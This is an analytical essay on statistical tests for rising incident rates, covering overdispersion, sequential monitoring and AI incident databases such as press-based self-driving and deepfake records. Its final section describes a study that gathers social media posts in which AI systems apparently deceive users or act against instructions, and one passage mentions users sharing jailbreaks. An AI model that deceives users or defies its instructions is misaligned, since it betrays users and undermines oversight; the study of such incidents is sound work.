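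Clusters can distort this ranking too. A computer with one failure that interrupts all ten of its virtual machines gets a p-value below 10⁻²², while a computer with three separate failures that interrupt one virtual machine each gets about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The first computer ranks far higher, although the second has failed more often and may be more likely to fail again.

Azure's interruption rate fell from about 70 per 100 machine-years to about 10 in roughly a year. Pandey and colleagues say their method of comparing rates played a big role, which is plausible. But Azure also adopted the interruption rate as a company-wide target during this time, so the fall doesn't show how much the method contributed.

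### Why medical statisticians advise against Poisson tests

Medical statisticians have mostly drawn the opposite conclusion from overdispersed data. In *Inferences and power analysis concerning two negative binomial distributions*, Aban, Cutter and Mavinga (2009) write that the Poisson model is inappropriate for such counts, and develop negative binomial methods for counts of lesions on MRI scans. According to Pandey and colleagues, Zhu and Lakkis also recommend against using a test when its distributional assumptions fail, because it then produces more false alarms.

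Horton, Kim and Saitz (2007), in *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, measured the increase. They simulated trials with two groups of 100 patients, both with an average of five drinks a day. They compared the groups using a two-sided test at a nominal 5% level and repeated each setting 2,500 times. The "robust" method in the table keeps the Poisson estimate of the rates but estimates their uncertainty from the observed spread of the data.

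| Variance (mean 5) | k | Poisson | Robust Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| 13.3 | 0.33 | 22.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 40 | 1.4 | 46.7% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| 70 | 2.6 | 58.4% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

The two-sided version of the inflation formula predicts the last three Poisson figures well, giving 23%, 49% and 60%. The error rate can exceed 50% because a two-sided test can falsely detect a decrease as well as an increase.

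Horton and colleagues chose these settings to resemble a real trial of whether a short motivational interview reduced drinking among hospital patients. Three months later, the 130 patients who had the interview averaged 4.36 drinks a day, and the 141 patients without it averaged 4.98. The Poisson model gave a p-value of 0.018. Seven other methods, including a permutation test, gave p-values between 0.46 and 0.81. An analyst who used only the Poisson model would have reported a benefit even though the trial provided almost no evidence of one.

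These findings are compatible with the Azure studies because Horton and colleagues measured false alarms at the nominal threshold, whereas Pandey and colleagues measured misses after adjusting the threshold.

The 2020 comparison with the Wald test has to be read the same way. Pandey and colleagues simulated negative binomial data with settings from Zhu and Lakkis, then ran the rate test and a negative binomial Wald test that had been given the true k. The two tests' curves of misses against false alarms were almost identical, even when they changed the settings. They prefer the rate test because it is simpler, still works when one group has no failures, and doesn't need a new variance formula for each process.

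However, the main purpose of the negative binomial test is to set the 5% threshold correctly, and the comparison removes that advantage by design. The rate test needs a look-up table to get the same threshold, and building the table requires k. So the comparison shows that a user with a good estimate of k can choose either test, but it doesn't help a regulator without one.

### Negative binomial tests in small samples

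Horton and colleagues' negative binomial test estimated k from the data and still had an error rate close to 5%, but it used data from 200 patients. Results from smaller samples are less reassuring.

*Power analysis for RNA-Seq differential expression studies* simulated gene counts with a mean of 20 and sample sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40. Both the Wald test and the likelihood-ratio test had error rates well above the nominal level, especially in the smallest samples, and the Wald test needed the larger correction. Taking the cutoffs from simulated null data instead of the usual chi-square distribution brought the error rates back to the nominal level. Azure's look-up table uses the same idea, but here it is applied to a test that already allows for overdispersion. A regulator with 12 months in each period has a sample size within this range, but usually has much lower counts.

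The size of the problem depends on the study design. *Power analysis for RNA-Seq differential expression studies using generalized linear mixed effects* simulated two measurements on each of 5 to 25 subjects. Its likelihood-ratio statistic followed the chi-square distribution closely when the fitted model matched the simulated data, and its Wald statistic was only slightly too large.

The gsDesignNB simulations of clinical trials favour the score test. They varied the event rate, k, and the minimum gap between one patient's events. In several settings, the Wald test produced somewhat too many false alarms, and simulation noise could not explain the excess. The score test never did this, though it was sometimes conservative and had slightly less power than planned. The choice of test affected false alarms much more than the choice of sample-size formula, since the two formulas gave sample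 sizes that differed by at most four patients.

In principle, a regulator could avoid choosing a distribution. Pigorsch, Hothorn and Konietschke (2025) argue in *Multiple Contrast Tests for Count Data* that small samples make it nearly impossible to check whether counts are Poisson, negative binomial or something else. They propose a bootstrap test that resamples each group separately and allows each to have its own variance. It can also make several comparisons at once, such as four new model versions against an old one. In their simulations, some standard methods produced too many false alarms. The bootstrap controlled false alarms in a range of situations but still produced too many in others.

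### Better tests for independent incidents

If incidents are independent, the rate test's main fault is that it is conservative. Gu and colleagues compared it with 12 alternatives, using 10,000 simulated datasets per setting and a nominal significance level of 5%. In settings equivalent to equal exposure, with baseline counts above 10, the rate test's actual error rate was 4% or less in two thirds of settings. The mid-p version's error rate stayed between 4% and 6% in all of them. The likelihood-ratio test was the most powerful, but its error rate was more often above 5% than below.

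When the later period has more exposure, as it usually does for a growing AI service, Gu and colleagues recommend a test that needs only a pocket calculator:

z = 2 × [√(n₁ + 3/8) − √(r(n₀ + 3/8))] / √(1 + r), where r = t₁/t₀

Taking square roots makes the variance of a Poisson count nearly constant, so the normal approximation works better. With 10 incidents in one period and 20 in the next, at equal exposure, z is 1.83 and the p-value is 0.034, compared with 0.049 from the rate test.

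The *E-test* of Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, which takes more computing, divides the difference between the two observed rates by its estimated standard deviation. It estimates a common rate from both periods together and adds up the probabilities, at that rate, of all pairs of counts that would give a result at least as large. In their exact calculations, the test's error rate exceeded the nominal rate only occasionally, and by a negligible amount.

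The gain is largest when counts are very small. For the seed buyer's counts of zero and three, the E-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.088 and a one-sided value of half that, 0.044. The E-test would therefore have supported the buyer's complaint at the 5% level, unlike the rate test. The rate test uses only records with exactly three seeds in total, and in one eighth of those, all three fall in the second sample. The E-test covers every possible total, many of which rarely produce such a lopsided result.

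The E-test's gain over the rate test is modest when there is more data. In an example about failures of aircraft components, the E-test needed 2,829 flying hours for 90% power, 7% fewer than the 3,039 needed by the rate test.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson report that the E-test reduces the required sample size by much more when the user tolerates a specified increase. With true rates of 4 and 1 and a tolerated difference of 2, the E-test needed 30 samples per group and the rate test needed 91. But the E-test was used to show that the difference was more than 2, while the rate test was used to show that the *ratio* was more than 3, which is harder when the true ratio is 4. A regulator who cares about the ratio should not expect so large a reduction.

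A court might object to any test whose error rate can exceed 5%. Wellek's *On powerful exact nonrandomized tests for the Poisson two-sample setting* avoids this problem by adapting a method that Boschloo published in 1970. The method raises the rate test's nominal threshold to use the spare part of the permitted error rate without exceeding the limit. The resulting test is almost as likely to detect a given rise in the incident rate as the optimal randomised test, and it needs no random draw.

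All of these gains depend on the incidents being independent. Clustering produces extra false positives, and the rate test's conservatism offsets a few of them. A more powerful Poisson test is less conservative, so it is a poor choice for a regulator who has not yet investigated whether the incidents share causes.

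## Repeated testing in established monitoring systems

The error rates given so far are for a single test, but most monitors test again every week or month. Suppose a regulator runs twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a year with no false alarm is 0.95¹², or 54%, so 46% of years would have at least one even if the underlying incident rate stayed the same. With 52 weekly tests, 93% of years would have at least one.

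Repeated testing produces more false alarms when incidents are clustered. If incidents come in pairs, the rate test's actual error rate is about 12% rather than 5%, and the share of years with a false alarm rises from 46% to about 78% with monthly tests. False alarms also increase with the number of operators tested. A regulator who tests 50 operators every month at an actual error rate of 5% should expect 30 false alarms a year.

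### Shared data and chosen baselines

Monthly tests are rarely independent, because they usually share data. If the regulator compares all twelve months with the same earlier month, at equal exposure and with large counts, only about 27% of years have any false alarms. The average is still 0.6 false alarms a year, but they are concentrated in fewer years, because an unusually quiet baseline month makes all the later months look like increases.

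Overlapping windows have a similar effect. Suppose the regulator knows the normal rate and each month compares it with the total for the latest twelve months. Consecutive totals have eleven months in common, so a year of these tests gives at least one false alarm a little under 20% of the time. One bad month stays in the total for a year and can cause a run of alarms, so six alarms in a row may be no more evidence than one.

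False alarms become much more common if the regulator chooses what to compare after seeing the counts. With an average of 2.5 incidents a month, six or more occur in only 4.2% of months, but 40% of years contain such a month. If the underlying rate has not changed and counts are large, comparing this year's worst month with last year's quietest gives a result significant at the 5% level in about 88% of years.

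A spike can also distort later comparisons. If it becomes part of the baseline, a real deterioration later is harder to detect. If the company makes a repair just after the spike, the count will probably fall whether or not the repair worked, because more ordinary months tend to follow unusually bad ones.

### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Twelve tests at 0.42% each give a false alarm in at most 5% of years, even if the tests share data. The stricter threshold reduces power. With 30 incidents and equal exposure, an alarm requires 23 incidents in the later period instead of 20, and the chance that a single test detects a doubling of the rate falls from 58% to 17%. The correction also doesn't account for clustering. If φ is 2 and the tests are independent, nearly a third of years still have a false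 alarm.

Software companies want to withdraw a faulty release within minutes. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix first gives a new release to a small, randomly chosen share of users or traffic. Its developers had been running ordinary tests several times during each trial to catch faults early, which raised the false alarm rate. The new tests keep that rate below a chosen limit however often the developers check the results. They compare whole distributions, such as the delay before a video starts, because a release can make the slowest cases worse without changing the average. The new tests assume independent observations, so they don't allow for clusters.

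*Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2025) provides a *confidence sequence* for counts of crashes or support calls. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the trial, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one planned analysis. The user can therefore stop the trial at any time.

The matching test uses an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the measure's expected value is at most 1 no matter when the user stops testing, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The user can raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20.

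The easiest version to calculate is an earlier one by Lindon and Malek, which Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, compare with their own. When two groups of equal size have the same incident rate, the next incident is equally likely to come from either. If the test gives equal weight to every possible value of that probability, then after n₀ incidents in one group and n₁ in the other,

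e-value = 2^n × n₀! n₁! / (n + 1)!

where n is the total. For 10 and 20 incidents this is only 1.15, far below 20. An exact two-to-one split doesn't trigger the alarm until it reaches 30 and 60. Part of the difference from the rate test is that this version looks for changes in both directions, but most of it is the price of being allowed to look after every incident.

Both versions allow the incident rate to change over time, for example because people use the service more in the evening, as long as it changes equally in both groups. They also assume Poisson arrivals, so clustered incidents can invalidate the guarantee. If every cause produces ten incidents in the same group, the e-value after the first cause is 2¹⁰/11, or about 93, and the test always gives a false alarm.

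In a randomised trial, however, some clusters do not distort the test. Suppose an outage unrelated to the new release makes 1,000 users call for help. A coin toss assigned each caller to a group, so the calls still divide like independent coin tosses as long as each user counts once. Clusters cause problems when they fall entirely within one group, such as ten virtual machines on one computer that all run the same release. Randomising whole computers and counting each computer once solves this problem.

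*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) drops the Poisson model and relies only on the random assignment. Its method allows for users who differ and for conditions that change during the trial. The method is approximate in small samples, allows only one event per user, and requires that one user's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome. A chatbot user who shares a jailbreak with people in the other group could violate that last condition.

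In one trial described in the 2024 paper, a streaming company changed its Android code to speed up playback, but a bug made playback crash. Support calls rose sharply, and the test detected the difference almost immediately. The company now uses the method on all its active trials. An AI company could run the same kind of randomized trial when it releases a new model, but a regulator comparing this year's incidents with last year's has no random assignment.

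### Cumulative-sum charts

Factories have long used *cumulative-sum* charts to watch a single stream of counts. Each month, the monitor adds the new incidents to a running score and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the score resets to zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, so several slightly bad months can trigger it even if none would be significant alone.

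Suppose a system normally has 1.25 incidents a month and the regulator wants to detect a doubling. The theoretically best allowance is the difference between the two monthly means divided by the logarithm of their ratio. This is 1.25/0.693, or about 1.8. Rounding this up to 2 keeps the score a whole number. With a threshold of 4, three incidents a month for four months in a row would trigger the alarm.

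If incidents are independent, this chart gives a false alarm once every 139 months on average and detects a doubling of the incident rate after about 7 months. Any such chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the user sets the average time between false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the normal rate is known and that incidents follow a Poisson process. If incidents come in pairs but still average 1.25 a month, a false alarm occurs every 25 months on average, or every 13 months if they come in fives. A negative binomial version of the chart can allow for the extra variation, but it requires a value for k, which is hard to estimate from sparse records.

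### The sequential test for vaccines

When a new vaccine is introduced, regulators want to learn of a serious side effect within weeks. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through health records, began weekly testing with a method from industrial quality control. That method compares the null hypothesis with one particular increase in risk. Its successor, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, allows for an increase of any size.

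*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) sets out the Poisson version. Let μ be the number of incidents expected so far at the normal rate, and c the number observed. If c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

c × log(c/μ) − (c − μ)

and otherwise it is zero. The monitor decides in advance when surveillance will end, measured in expected incidents, and calculates a critical value that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period to 5%. If surveillance ends at 10 expected incidents, the critical value is about 3.5. Twenty incidents when 10 were expected give 3.9, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

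That result depends on knowing that 10 is the normal number. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns that monitors often estimate the baseline from earlier records and treat the estimate as exact, which overstates the evidence. A conditional version of MaxSPRT accounts for uncertainty in the baseline.

The test also assumes that incidents are independent. This assumption is reasonable for most vaccine side effects, since one person's seizure rarely causes another's, but much less reasonable for incidents involving copies of the same AI model. If each cause produced five incidents, the first cause alone would trigger a false alarm about 21% of the time in this example, because the alarm goes off if that cause occurs before the expected count reaches about 1.16. Requiring a minimum number of incidents before any alarm, as the 2015 paper proposes, would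 help only if the minimum were larger than the usual cluster.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* shows that the monitor can add missed incidents to the next test without raising the false alarm rate, but has to adjust the critical value when investigators withdraw reports of events that turn out not to be real. A regulator who tests AI incident reports before anyone has investigated them would need a similar adjustment.

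Real vaccine data show how much error can remain after correcting for repeated tests. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) used *negative controls*, health problems that the 2009 swine flu vaccine does not cause, so any alarm about them is false. The table gives the share of negative controls that raised an alarm at a nominal 5% level. The historical design compared rates in vaccinated people with earlier rates, and the self-controlled design compared different periods for the same person.

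| Correction | Historical comparison | Self-controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| MaxSPRT and calibration | 5.4% | 4.3% |

MaxSPRT removed less than half of the excess false alarms in the historical comparison. Calibration, which uses the negative controls to estimate systematic error, removed nearly all the rest. People monitoring self-driving cars could calibrate with events that a software update can't affect, such as other drivers hitting a legally parked car. If the recorded rate of these events also rises after the update, reporting, exposure or traffic has probably changed.

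The Vaccine Safety Datalink encountered this kind of problem when its staff tested their methods on older vaccines. An early type of whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had found the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

For this reason, a MaxSPRT alarm is best treated as a prompt to investigate. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 vaccine studies that used rapid repeated analysis. Ten tested weekly and five monthly. Eleven used some form of MaxSPRT. Only a third followed up their signals with a more robust study.

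### Outbreak detection

Public health agencies routinely deal with clusters because infectious diseases spread from person to person. They also monitor far more series than most regulators do. Even for a single disease, a false alarm rate of 1% per week produces at least one false alarm in about 41% of years.

Farrington and colleagues published the best-known algorithm in 1996, for the weekly laboratory reports of infections in England and Wales. It fits a quasi-Poisson regression to counts from the same season in earlier years, with a trend where the data support one. Ignoring the uncertainty in the fitted values and a correction for skewness, the alarm threshold is

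expected count + 2.58 × √(φ × expected count)

where 2.58 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5% of the time. If 10 cases are expected and φ is 2, the threshold is about 21.5. A Poisson threshold would be about 18.2, and would give false alarms in about 3.4% of weeks instead of 0.5%.

Past outbreaks would raise both the expected count and φ, and so hide new ones. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to any past week whose count was well above its fitted value. The 1996 version did this for weeks more than about one standard deviation above. Roughly one ordinary week in six is that high by chance, so the algorithm discounted normal variation and set its threshold too low. In 2013, Noufaily and colleagues raised the cutoff to 2.58 standard deviations, which only about one ordinary week in 200 exceeds. They also used more of the past data to estimate the seasonal pattern.

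*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* compared the original algorithm with revised quasi-Poisson and negative binomial versions on real records of 959 diseases. The original's false alarm rate was typically about twice that of the revised versions, which performed similarly, though the negative binomial was slightly better. All three algorithms gave false alarms more often for common diseases, but the group of rarest diseases produced the most false alarms in total because it contained so many diseases.

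The comparison left out another 1,345 diseases because they never had five cases within four weeks, the minimum for an alarm. Such a minimum prevents alarms over one or two cases of a rare disease, but it would be a poor rule for deaths caused by AI systems, because four in a month might be a disaster.

An algorithm that raises fewer false alarms can miss more outbreaks. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* tested six algorithms on hospital infections. The Farrington algorithm detected all seven sporadic outbreaks, while a negative binomial cumulative-sum chart missed two. But on infections always present in the hospital, the Farrington algorithm produced six of the nine results with too many false alarms.

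Unlike a test for a rising incident rate, these systems are meant to detect clusters. A hospital wants an alarm when ten patients catch the same infection, even if the long-run infection rate hasn't changed. An AI company likewise wants to know immediately about ten failures from one faulty update. Those failures count as one cause when judging the trend, so the company could use an outbreak algorithm to find clusters quickly and a separate test that counts causes to check for a rising rate.

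Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) extend the method to several sites at once in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, which could be useful to a regulator with many operators. They designed the algorithm to detect unusual sick leave and identify the companies where it occurs. Their negative binomial model lets each site have its own normal level, so a company doesn't raise an alarm just because it has many absences every year.

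### Trend reports for medical devices

Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report some statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents and expected side effects. Article 87 generally requires an individual report for each serious incident, without any statistical test. However, serious side effects that the manufacturer has already documented and quantified come under Article 88's trend reporting instead.

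A statistically significant increase in frequency or severity must be reported only if it could also significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks.

The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and must state both in its surveillance plan. The test compares the observed frequency with the "foreseeable" frequency in the device's technical documentation, so the manufacturer also sets the baseline. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's group of national device regulators, prescribes no test or significance level. It refers manufacturers to two technical documents and tells them to pick the techniques that best suit their data. It also asks them to count events worldwide, which gives the test more power.

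Two manufacturers with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions if one used a monthly Poisson test and the other a yearly negative binomial test. A trend report must state the threshold, method and observation period, so regulators can see these choices, but they receive a report only if the manufacturer's own method finds an increase.

The draft guidance also allows manufacturers to choose baselines after a spike. When a new type of event appears, the manufacturer investigates it, adds it to the documentation as an expected event and quantifies it. If the estimate comes from the burst that first drew attention to the problem, the baseline will be too high. The draft also suggests that a corrective action can count as effective once the number of events falls below the threshold and no new countries report any. After a spike, this may happen without any corrective action,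 or because fewer people use the device.

Article 88 does not distinguish between AI-based devices and others. An AI system that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, so a rise in minor errors could require a trend report. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device, even if people ask it about their symptoms. For laboratory diagnostics, a parallel law also covers significant increases in expected wrong results, and the draft gives false positives and false negatives as an example. That fits AI classifiers well, because their makers already publish error rates that can serve as a baseline.

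Manufacturers of AI-based devices may also have duties under the EU's AI Act. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025) explains how the Act applies alongside the medical device rules and treats the device's manufacturer as the AI system's "provider". In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both sets of rules that, according to Medical Device Network, would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category.

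The proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, would also remove Article 88's condition that the risks be unacceptable. Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* in September 2026 that there was still time to influence the package. If this change passes, manufacturers will have to report more increases, and more will depend on the statistical test each manufacturer chooses.

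## What AI incident records show

Researchers and volunteers compile most AI incident records from press articles or social media posts. Few records include any measure of exposure. Self-driving cars have the best records, because California requires companies that test them to report each collision within ten days and their autonomous miles every year.

### Self-driving cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies disease surveillance methods to self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press coverage. It found 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, covered in 565 press reports.

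In the incident records, monthly counts have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so the dispersion ratio φ is 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a Poisson process. The share of months without an incident is 57%, also close to the 54% expected from a Poisson process with this mean. A negative binomial model fits barely better than a Poisson model. With a φ of 1.2, the rate test gives a false alarm about 7% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

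Some of the excess comes from growth in the expected count over the years, which spreads the counts around their overall mean even when incidents are independent. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the expected count grew by 44% about every 37 months. A steady trend of that size would by itself produce a φ of about 1.08, so clusters or a fluctuating rate would account for little of the excess. An analyst should therefore fit the trend before estimating φ.

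### Incidents or press reports

The same paper also reports that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in both of its case studies, including the one on these cars. At that ratio, the false alarm rate would be about 32%, so it matters a good deal which figure applies.

The larger figure almost certainly describes press reports, counted in the month they came out. Abraham and colleagues call the ratio of 1.2 modest compared with their analysis by report date. The paper's forecasting models are also consistent with this. One leaves a residual variance of 65, nearly 15 times the average of 4.4 press reports a month. The same kind of model fitted to incidents leaves a residual variance of 0.75.

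The average incident in this record generated 7.5 press reports, so reports come in clusters. Running the rate test on reports instead of incidents would mainly test whether the latest big story got more coverage than the previous one.

The direction of the trend depends on which date is used. Incidents became more frequent when counted by the date they happened (p = 0.007), but Abraham and colleagues found a decline when they counted by date of report. The early fatal crashes probably drew far more coverage than later, milder incidents.

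A rate test supports the rise. Of the 75 incidents, 39 fell in the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024, which are 37.5% of the period. With months as the exposure, the test gives a p-value of 0.007, or about 0.013 after adjusting for overdispersion (φ = 1.2). In the paper's ordinary regression, the monthly count also grows by 0.006 incidents each month, almost exactly the same trend, but the printed p-value is 0.775. With a monthly variance of 0.75, that slope would have a p-value of about 0.004, so either the slope or the p-value is probably a misprint.

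### Incidents per mile

Incidents per month can rise without a rise in incidents per mile if deployment is growing. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade.

According to California's mileage figures, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles over the same 48 months, so the 39 incidents amount to 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The 95% interval implied by that p-value runs from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles over the four years to a rise of about 0.9. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than growing risk. They may well be right, but the data are also compatible with a rate that rose by half.

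The numerator doesn't match the denominator either. The incidents come from several jurisdictions, while the miles were all driven in California. Some incidents involve Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, and one of the 75 involves Waze, a navigation app, during a wildfire. For similar reasons, Abraham and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison with human drivers, who have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

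### How well press coverage tracks collisions

California's mandatory collision reports provide a more complete record for checking the press-based AI Incident Database. Over 85 months, the database recorded 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for slow coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

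Small numbers explain part of the weak correlation. If the press reported one collision in 14 at random, and the monthly number of collisions had a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 5, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation is 0.12, so the press record probably isn't a random sample.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once for each series. The two classifications matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance alone.

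The clearest failure of press-based records involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average in the press record rose over the next six months because the suspension was a big story, so a regulator who relied on the press would have wrongly concluded that the risk had grown.

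Abraham and colleagues compared incident rates in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including crashes, new rules and suspensions. None made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. They call this result informative and attribute it to the industry's quick reaction to crashes. A simpler explanation is that the test had little power to detect a change, because six months contain only about four incidents. Even if an event had doubled the incident rate, the test would have detected it only about one time in five.

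Abraham and colleagues' own remedy is expert judgement. They read the incident reports and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. In their summary for the ICML conference, they say this reading recovers boundaries that the statistics miss. But they already knew the history of the industry, so it was not much of a test. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the count mostly reflect changes in mileage. The method is a reasonable way to reconstruct where cars were deployed, but a regulator can't use it to find out whether the cars became more dangerous, because it assumes that this rarely happens.

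### Reporting delay

On average, 170 days passed between a self-driving incident and a press report about it. Most reports came much sooner, and a few very late ones raise the average. The log-normal curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of 17 days. Under this curve, 59% of reports appear within a month, 82% within six months and 88% within a year.

These delays hide recent increases, because the latest period is always the least complete. If a regulator compared two half-years on the day the second one ended, the record would contain about 86% of the incidents from the first but only 69% of those from the second. If there were really 10 incidents and then 20, the regulator would see about 9 and 14, and the rate test would give a p-value of 0.20 instead of 0.049.

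The regulator can allow for this in the rate test by multiplying each period's exposure by the share of its incidents that should already be on record. The later period's share of the exposure then falls from 50% to 45%, and the p-value for counts of 9 and 14 falls from 0.20 to 0.09. It doesn't return to 0.049 because the adjustment doesn't add the missing incidents to the counts.

Epidemiologists usually use *nowcasting* instead, scaling up recent counts to estimate the final ones. Abraham and colleagues do this for deepfakes, the other subject of their paper, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. Scaled counts are useful for plotting a curve, but they shouldn't be treated as real incidents in a test. Multiplying a Poisson count by five makes each early report represent five incidents, so φ is five, as if incidents came in clusters of five.

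Both corrections work only if the pattern of reporting delays stays the same, and it often doesn't. Early deepfake incidents often took years to enter the database, but since 2021 the median delay has been one day. If the regulator in the example applied the old delays after reporting had become almost immediate, the correction alone would make the rate seem to rise by about 23%.

A cruder method avoids estimating the delays. The regulator waits, say, 90 days after the second period ends, then counts only the incidents in each period that were recorded within 90 days of happening. This delays the test by three months and discards late reports, but it gives every incident the same amount of time to be recorded. It still fails if reporting has become faster, because more incidents would then be recorded within 90 days even if no more had happened.

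### News databases

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. It held 1,200 incidents, linked to about 5,300 press reports, by October 2025 and had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026. It therefore added about 44 incidents a month over those nine and a half months, up from an average of about 20 a month before.

The AI Incident Database's editors link all press reports of an event to one incident, which removes the most obvious clusters. But the number of new entries still doesn't measure how many incidents happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026. The database had added "over sixty" in June and July 2025. With months as the exposure, the rate test would give this increase a p-value below 1%.

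Atherton warns against this kind of reading because the entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search back through the local press, which added 15 incidents, including one from August 2025. The batch also includes older chatbot and robotaxi incidents.

Of the first 122 incidents in the batch, only 41 happened between May and July 2026. Most of the others happened earlier, one of them in 2020, and a few have no date. The number of incidents added is therefore a poor measure of how many happened in that period. Counting incidents by the date they happened is better, but this undercounts recent months because their incidents are still being added. If editors search one country's archives and not another's, the older incidents they add can also create a misleading rise or fall in any year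 they cover.

The OECD's much larger monitor groups news articles automatically and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. OECD staff note that coverage of these has recently grown but makes up a smaller share of all AI news. Dividing by all AI news roughly controls for the press's interest in AI, but not for exposure. If companies launch more products and reporters write about them, the share falls even if the systems cause just as much harm as before.

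The count for one type of incident also depends on which person or model classifies the reports. Researchers at MIT use language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports for a public tracker, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. If the tracker switches to a model that classifies incidents differently, a category's count can jump because of the switch alone. Reclassifying the old incidents with the new model would prevent this.

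### Deepfakes

In Abraham and colleagues' second case, deepfake incidents, nobody knows the exposure. They found 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, about 14 in the first five years and about 280 in the 43 months from March 2022, so the monthly rate rose roughly 27-fold.

Chance can't explain a rise that large. After fitting a trend, search interest and a measure of exposure, Abraham and colleagues report a dispersion (φ) of 1.85, which would raise the Poisson test's false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%. The rise would still be significant at a φ of 50.

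It is hard to separate the rise in incidents from the rise in the use of deepfake tools, because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that eight open-source deepfake projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. A star works like a bookmark, so someone can star a project and never run it. The count also misses fraudsters who use commercial voice-cloning services.

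For the most recent period, the answer depends on the exposure measure. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, twice the rate of the previous two years. But the risk, measured as incidents per star and adjusted for search interest, was back near its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes really became less risky or the number of stars simply grew faster than the number of incidents.

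They do argue that one conclusion is robust: the adjusted risk rose around early 2022 and stayed higher. The shift appears under several different settings, although in one of them it comes in September 2021. They set the negative binomial parameter k to 1.5, even though 0.5 fitted the data better, because low values left too little variation for their method of detecting shifts. This choice would be a serious problem if the result depended on it, but they report the same shift with k set to 0.5.

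Their tests of individual policies are much less convincing. They report that deepfake risk fell significantly after a TikTok policy change in August 2020 (p = 0.002) and rose significantly after Facebook announced a deepfake detection contest (p = 0.006). Each test compares the three months before the event with the three months after. The database was then recording 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each window would contain about one incident. With equal exposure, the rate test cannot give a significant result from fewer than five incidents. The significant p-values probably come from how the method converts months with no incidents into a continuous risk score, and they are poor evidence that the TikTok policy worked.

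### Posts about scheming agents

The fastest-growing record comes from social media. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system appears to deceive its user or act against instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first five months of results.

The incident records come from 3.4 million posts collected between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded most of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

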